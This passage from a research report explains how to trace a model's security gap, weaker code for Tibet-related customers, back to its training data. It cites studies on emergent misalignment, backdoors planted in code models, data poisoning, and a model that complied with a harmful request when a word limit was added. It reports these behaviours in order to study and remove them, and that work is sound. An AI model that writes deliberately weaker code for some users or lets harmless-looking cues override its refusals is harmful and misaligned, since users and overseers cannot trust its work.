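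In *Concept Influence* (2026), researchers also traced emergent misalignment to particular training examples. They fine-tuned models on four mixed datasets, one of which was half secure and half insecure code. They ranked the examples by their estimated influence on traits such as "evil", then removed the highest-ranked ones and retrained to check the ranking. Examples within a category were not equally harmful, so the label "insecure" did not predict how much damage an example would do.

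*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) likewise reports that attribution can find the examples that cause the most misalignment, but that these differ between models. If the same is true of insecure code, a list of harmful files identified using an open model such as StarCoder2 might not apply to DeepSeek-R1. Both papers measured broad misalignment, not the security of the models' code.

### Comparing the methods

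Every method below needs the training data or a convincing substitute. Without R1's corpus, outsiders can calculate how R1 would respond to a file from The Stack v3, but they can't determine whether R1 learned from that file.

| Method | Access needed | Cost | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text matching (OLMoTrace, BM25) | Searchable corpus and the model's answer | Low for each search, once the index exists | Similar text was in the corpus |
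| CodeTracer | Fine-tuning files and one insecure answer | About 47 seconds and $0.33 per answer | Certain files contain the same flaw |
| Influence functions (EK-FAC) | Weights and corpus | Passes over the data to estimate curvature, plus a gradient for every candidate | Which files the finished model is sensitive to |
| TracIn | Corpus and several checkpoints | A gradient for every example at every checkpoint | Which files pushed the model towards an answer, ignoring later steps |
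| Unrolled methods | Corpus, checkpoints, order of the data and training settings | Depends on the method, and grows with the length of the run | Approximate effect of skipping an example, best for short runs with small steps |
| MAGIC | Everything needed to repeat the training run | 3 to 5 training runs per measurement | Nearly exact effect of small removals, so far only in small training runs |
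| Datamodels | Corpus and the means to train many models | Many training runs | Average effect of removing examples, if effects add up |
| TRAK | Corpus and weights, preferably of several models | A gradient for every example in every model | A rough ranking, unreliable in large corpora |
| TrackStar | Corpus, weights and statistics from training | A gradient for every passage, and 87 terabytes for 365 million passages | Candidates from an entire pretraining corpus |
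| Counterfactual retraining | Everything needed to repeat the training run | At least one full run for each set of files, and more to allow for chance | Whether removing the files changes the model's behaviour |

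## Tracing a security gap to its training sources

No study published by early December 2026 seems to have traced a security gap between customers to training data. The closest work on code is by Gao and colleagues, whose CodeTracer links insecure completions to training files. But they studied only planted backdoors and set aside other causes, such as unbalanced data. An investigator would have to combine steps that researchers have so far tested separately, mostly on social bias, refusals and emergent misalignment.

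### Turning the gap into one number

An attribution method needs a measurement that changes smoothly with the model's weights. A vulnerability rate doesn't qualify, because a judge's verdict on a finished program has no gradient. Probabilities do. For each task t, the investigator takes a program up to the point where the mistake would occur, then writes one insecure line and one secure line that could come next. The model's preference for the insecure line is the same contrast as before, now calculated for each task and cue:

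m(t, cue) = log P(insecure line | t, cue) − log P(secure line | t, cue)

and the gap over T tasks is

D = (1/T) × Σ [m(t, cue) − m(t, neutral)]

If the model always wrote one of the two lines, CrowdStrike's rates of 19 and 27.2 percent would correspond to preferences of −1.45 and −0.98, so D would be about 0.47. Longer lines have lower probabilities, so the investigator should choose lines of similar length or divide each log probability by the number of tokens. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides by the number of tokens to compare stereotyped sentences with their opposites.

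D can also cover a missing login check, which has no insecure token of its own. The investigator compares the line that performs the check with the line that would come next without it. For a reasoning model such as R1, the investigator should also insert the reasoning the model wrote under each prompt, or D will exclude any effect that passes through it.

Tracing a single insecure answer to its training files would mostly return code about the task, because the files from which the model learned what a login page looks like make the whole answer more likely. The table shows this with invented numbers for how much each file raised the log probability of a line.

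| Training file | Insecure, Tibet | Secure, Tibet | Insecure, neutral | Secure, neutral | Effect on D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long tutorial on login pages | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Insecure login page that names no place | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Insecure login page for a Tibetan school | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Attributing only the insecure answer for Tibet would rank the tutorial first and the Tibetan school last. Subtracting the scores for the secure line removes the tutorial's effect, and subtracting those for the neutral prompt removes the effect of ordinary bad code.

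*Concept Influence* gives a real example of the problem. A model trained on bad opinions encouraged a user to take violent revenge, in an answer that also happened to mention identity verification and privacy. Influence functions linked the answer to training data about legal terms, tax relief and cooking. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* avoids this by comparing ten sampled answers to each question. It weights each answer by how far its alignment score is above or below the average, so that whatever all ten have in common cancels out.

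Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared stand-ins for a model's behaviour in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* and found that the choice of measurement can change the result. The investigator should therefore check that tasks with a high D also show a large gap in the programs the model writes. It is also wise to keep some tasks out of the attribution and use them only to test its conclusions.

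### Adding up influence by group

Suppose I(z) is the estimated amount by which D would fall if the developer removed training example z. The usual estimate for a group G is the sum

I(G) = Σ I(z), over every z in G

For a gap involving Tibet, five kinds of group would be worth adding up:

- code that mentions Tibet, together with its documentation
- news, encyclopaedia articles and official statements about Tibet
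- code sorted by estimated security, whether or not it names a place
- files that a screening for poison has flagged
- post-training examples about Tibet and other subjects sensitive in China

Investigators can label the political text in training data when the data is public. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) reports the political leaning of documents sampled from each training stage of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. About 5.8 percent of the main pretraining sample leaned left or right, compared with 1.6 percent of the examples that taught the model to follow instructions. A file that mentions Tibet and also looks planted belongs to more than one group, so the investigator should report overlaps separately to avoid double counting.

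Summed influence scores are better for ranking groups of training examples by their effect than for measuring how large each effect is. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) found that predicted group effects correlated well with real ones on a range of datasets, even when the predicted sizes were far off. It also showed mathematically that this correlation is not guaranteed in general.

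Similar files often cause errors. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adds a term for every pair of examples in the group, and the term is large when both examples push the model the same way. On six small models, this raised the correlation between predictions and the results of real retraining by up to 0.67. But the extra term only accounts for curvature in the measurement. In the earlier model with three programs, the prediction is a straight-line function of the weight, so the term would be zero and the large error for removing A and B together would remain.

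### Influence per example and in total

The files with the highest scores may explain very little of a gap. The numbers in this table are invented, except for D, which is 0.47, as calculated from CrowdStrike's rates.

| Group | Examples | Influence per example (millionths) | Total influence | Compared with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected poison | 40 | 500 | 0.020 | 4% |
| Other code that mentions Tibet | 7,100 | 10 | 0.071 | 15% |
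| Prose about Tibet | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.090 | 19% |
| Post-training examples on sensitive subjects | 3,000 | 80 | 0.240 | 51% |

Removing the suspicious files would lower the vulnerability rate for Tibet only from 27.2 to about 26.8 percent, while removing the post-training examples would lower it to about 22.7 percent. But each suspicious file has 50 times as much influence as an ordinary file of Tibetan code, so an investigator who read only the top 40 results would see only suspicious files and might conclude that poisoning caused the gap.

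Influence per example is still useful for finding tampering, because an attacker wants a large effect from few files, but a developer deciding what to fix needs to know the total influence.

The percentages compare each group with the gap. They don't have to add up to 100, because some training data, such as secure code written for Tibetan customers, narrows the gap. In a fully trained model, the gradients of all the examples cancel out, so an influence function's scores for the whole corpus add up to zero. Here, the scores for everything outside the four groups would total −0.421.

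Totals can be informative even when the individual scores are mostly noise. Suppose the score of each document about Tibet has a random error of 30 millionths, a hundred times the document's real influence. Independent errors partly cancel, so the error in the total grows only with the square root of the number of documents. For 300,000 documents it is about 0.016, well below the total influence of 0.09. But if the method makes the same mistake on every document, the errors add up.

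### Removing a group and retraining

An influence total is a prediction, which the investigator tests by retraining the model without the group. The investigator then measures D and has a judge score real programs, using the tasks not used in the attribution.

The same experiment has to be repeated with random groups of equal size, because removing data can change a model whatever the data contains. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones. A model trained on the mixture gave misaligned answers 18.7 percent of the time. When they removed the half that EK-FAC ranked highest, the rate fell to 12.2 percent, which looks like a success. Removing a random half lowered it to 13.9 percent, so nearly three quarters of the improvement had nothing to do with EK-FAC's ranking. (A language model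 that simply read the examples did far better, and removing the half it chose brought the rate to zero.)

With 19 random groups, the suspected group has a one in 20 chance of producing the largest fall by luck. Files drawn from the whole corpus would be a weak control, since most have nothing to do with logins. A better control would be login pages that name other places and match the suspected files in length and programming language.

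Each version of the data also needs several training runs. Yahia and colleagues compared ten models trained on the same data with different random seeds. The models' overall scores on a test of social bias differed by at most 3.9 percentage points, but their scores for bias about physical appearance differed by 19.4. A security gap for one region could vary as much between runs. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* used 12 runs for each version of its data, which contained bad career advice. Removing the most influential fifth of the data reduced the misalignment rate from about 45 to 40 percent, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55 percent. Removing a random fifth made almost no difference.

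Restarting from a saved checkpoint takes less compute than training from scratch, but the checkpoint has to come from before the model learned the association. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, Yahia and colleagues found that social bias rose most steeply in the first 7 percent of pretraining. If a link between Tibet and bad code forms as early, restarting from a checkpoint halfway through training would leave it in place, and the investigator might wrongly rule out the group as the cause.

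Removing files takes away their code as well as the link to Tibet. To separate these effects, the investigator could keep every file and replace "Tibet" with the name of an invented region. If that closes the gap, the gap depended on the name and the flaw appearing together in the training data.

### A harmful behaviour that depends on wording

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) is the closest existing work to tracing a security gap, because it traces a behaviour that depends on an irrelevant part of the prompt. OLMo 2 refused a request to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, but complied when the request included "no more than 50 words".

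Goodfire's researchers compared checkpoints and found that the behaviour grew sharply during preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of accepted and rejected answers. They recorded the model's internal activity for answers from before and after this stage, and averaged the differences to get a single direction. They ranked all 378,000 training pairs by how closely the difference between the accepted and rejected answers matched that direction. In most of the highest-ranked pairs, the accepted answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused.

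Removing the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs and repeating the preference training cut harmful answers by 63 percent. Swapping the accepted and rejected answers in those pairs instead cut harmful answers by 78 percent but slightly reduced mathematics performance. Twenty language models had written the answers in the dataset, and leaving out the data from the four worst cut harmful answers by 84 percent. A group that the investigator can name in advance may therefore be a better target than a list of high-scoring examples.

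The same approach should work for code, with secure and insecure programs in place of refusals and harmful answers. It would probably be harder, because a secure program and an insecure one may differ by only one login check, which is a much smaller difference than that between a refusal and a full answer. The investigator would also have to subtract the direction for a neutral customer, or the search would find training examples that make code less secure for everyone.

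### Adding the data to a clean model

Removing a group of training examples tests whether the security gap depends on it, and adding the group to the training data of a model without the gap tests whether it is enough to cause the gap. Rosser and Lee ran both tests on refusals. Removing the examples that their methods ranked highest made the model refuse less. A model trained only on programming problems rarely refused until they added those examples.

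A failure to produce the behaviour is harder to interpret. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated "misaligned persona" patterns inside four models. Many were about villains, domination or manipulation. Training on these human-written documents mainly made the models incoherent. But after training on questions and answers that a language model wrote based on the same documents, Google's Gemma 3 gave misaligned answers 10.4 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent when the questions and answers were based on random documents.

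Training a finished model on raw news articles about Tibet might likewise have no effect, even if such articles had contributed to the gap during pretraining. Training it on the articles rewritten as chatbot answers might produce a gap, but that would test different data.

In *Poison with Style* (2026), training code models on vulnerable programs from The Stack did not significantly increase some serious flaws, including SQL injection. The paper attributes the models' low rate of insecure code mainly to their earlier safety training. This is some evidence against the idea that a modest amount of bad public code can easily make a finished model insecure. For regional code, the fairest test would start from a base model and mix in the suspected files at about the rate they occur in a real corpus. A control model would be trained on the same files with a different place name.

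### Tracing influence across training stages

Influence scores describe small changes around one particular set of weights, which complicates the post-training row in the invented table. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* warns against comparing scores from different checkpoints, so an investigator can't score news articles on the base model and political examples on the finished model, then conclude that the source with the larger total had more influence.

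*Multi-Stage Influence Function* (2020) proposes a way to trace the effect of a pretraining example through later training. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) extends this method to language models and reports that it finds the sources of facts better than ordinary influence functions do. Neither paper applies the method to code security.

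Related behaviours start at different stages of training. In the models Yahia and colleagues studied, social bias rose early and then changed little, and stereotypes that were more common in the corpus tended to be stronger in the model. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) likewise traces models' cognitive biases mainly to pretraining, although it tested their origin in only two base models and with two sets of instructions. Refusals, however, seem to come largely from post-training, and so did the behaviour that Goodfire traced.

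If a model writes worse code for Tibet because of something like a stereotype, it probably learned the stereotype from the pretraining corpus, and may well have learned it from prose rather than code. If the behaviour is more like a partial refusal, it more likely comes from post-training. The Llama student's apparent bias makes post-training the more likely source.

Removing a whole source may also have side effects. Yahia and colleagues compared models trained with and without Reddit. Leaving Reddit out brought gender bias closer to neutral on two tests, but racial bias rose on one test and fell on the other. A developer who removed a source to protect Tibetan customers would therefore need to measure the security gap for other groups too.

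### What outsiders can test

How much of this an investigator can do depends on what the developer has published.

| Access | Examples | What is possible | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, training data and checkpoints | OLMo 2 and 3 | Every step, including retraining without a group | Nothing in principle, though a full run is expensive |
| Weights only | DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-Coder | Calculate D and its gradient, score files from a substitute corpus, add data | Finding the real training files or removing them |
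| API only | Many commercial models | Measure the vulnerability gap, and sometimes token probabilities or the effect of extra training | Gradients, internal activity and the original data |

DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Coder belong in the middle row because their developers released the weights but not the training data. How much code developers use to train modern models in general, and which code, is an open question according to *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of research on where training data comes from.

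A substitute corpus can help when a model's training data is unpublished. Vetter and colleagues used open web documents in place of the training data for Llama, Qwen and Gemma. Quinzan, Munir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions*, used part of The Stack v2 to estimate the curvature for three such code models. They could then often recognise batches of prompts that led to insecure code, but they did not try to find which training files were responsible.

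For R1, a high score for a file in The Stack would mean that further training on that file should widen the gap, whether or not DeepSeek used it. The investigator could test this by training R1's base model on the file, but the strongest possible conclusion is that the file can cause a gap.

Studying an open model would allow a stronger conclusion, but about a system other than R1. The investigator would first have to find an open model with a security gap, and none of the published audits reports one for OLMo. The results also might not carry over to R1. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* compared how different models ranked the same examples. The correlations between models were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for bad car advice and sometimes negative for career and education advice, whereas rankings from two training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85.

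An investigator with only API access can only test how outputs change with inputs, unless the developer helps. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* mentions that Anthropic traced some of Claude's false statements to training datasets containing fictional stories about misaligned AI. DeepSeek and Alibaba could run a similar search on their own data.

### How a trace can fail

The cause of a security gap may be spread across too many training examples to remove. Rosser and Lee studied seven habits that OLMo 3 showed after a scaled-down version of its post-training, including a tendency to give answers friendly to the Chinese government. They ranked 25,000 training examples by several methods, removed the top 10 or 25 percent and retrained. Except for refusals, this generally reduced the habits no more than removing random examples did. Only about 0.2 percent of the examples told users that their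 feelings were "valid" or something similar, yet removing 10 percent of the data did not make the model say so less often.

Training on programming problems alone also brought out most of the habits. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned them as part of an assistant's character, and that almost any chatbot training would bring them out. If R1's attitude to Tibet is part of a similar set of traits, removing every post-training example that mentions Tibet might not reduce the security gap.

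Two kinds of data may also produce a large gap only in combination. Suppose the model learns insecure habits from ordinary code, and political training data determines which customers it applies them to. In an invented example, the gap is 0.47 with both kinds of data, 0.05 without the political examples and 0.10 without the insecure code. Removing the political examples closes 89 percent of the gap and removing the insecure code closes 79 percent, so each could look like the main cause. The investigator needs four models to detect this: one trained with both kinds of data, one with only the insecure code, one with only the political examples, and one with neither.

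Regional code may also not be labeled by region. If a search finds only a third of the relevant files because the others contain "Lhasa" or a Tibetan name instead, it will underestimate the total influence of regional code. The security gap may then persist after retraining because the missed files are still in the training data. A classifier that reads whole projects would miss fewer of them.

Synthetic data can hide the original source of a flaw. If a developer trains a model on another model's answers, attribution will trace the flaw only as far as those answers, although it may come from the other model's corpus. The OLMo 2 dataset recorded which model wrote its examples, so Goodfire could group them by model. Without such a record, a developer might blame its own Tibetan examples for a bias copied from someone else's model.
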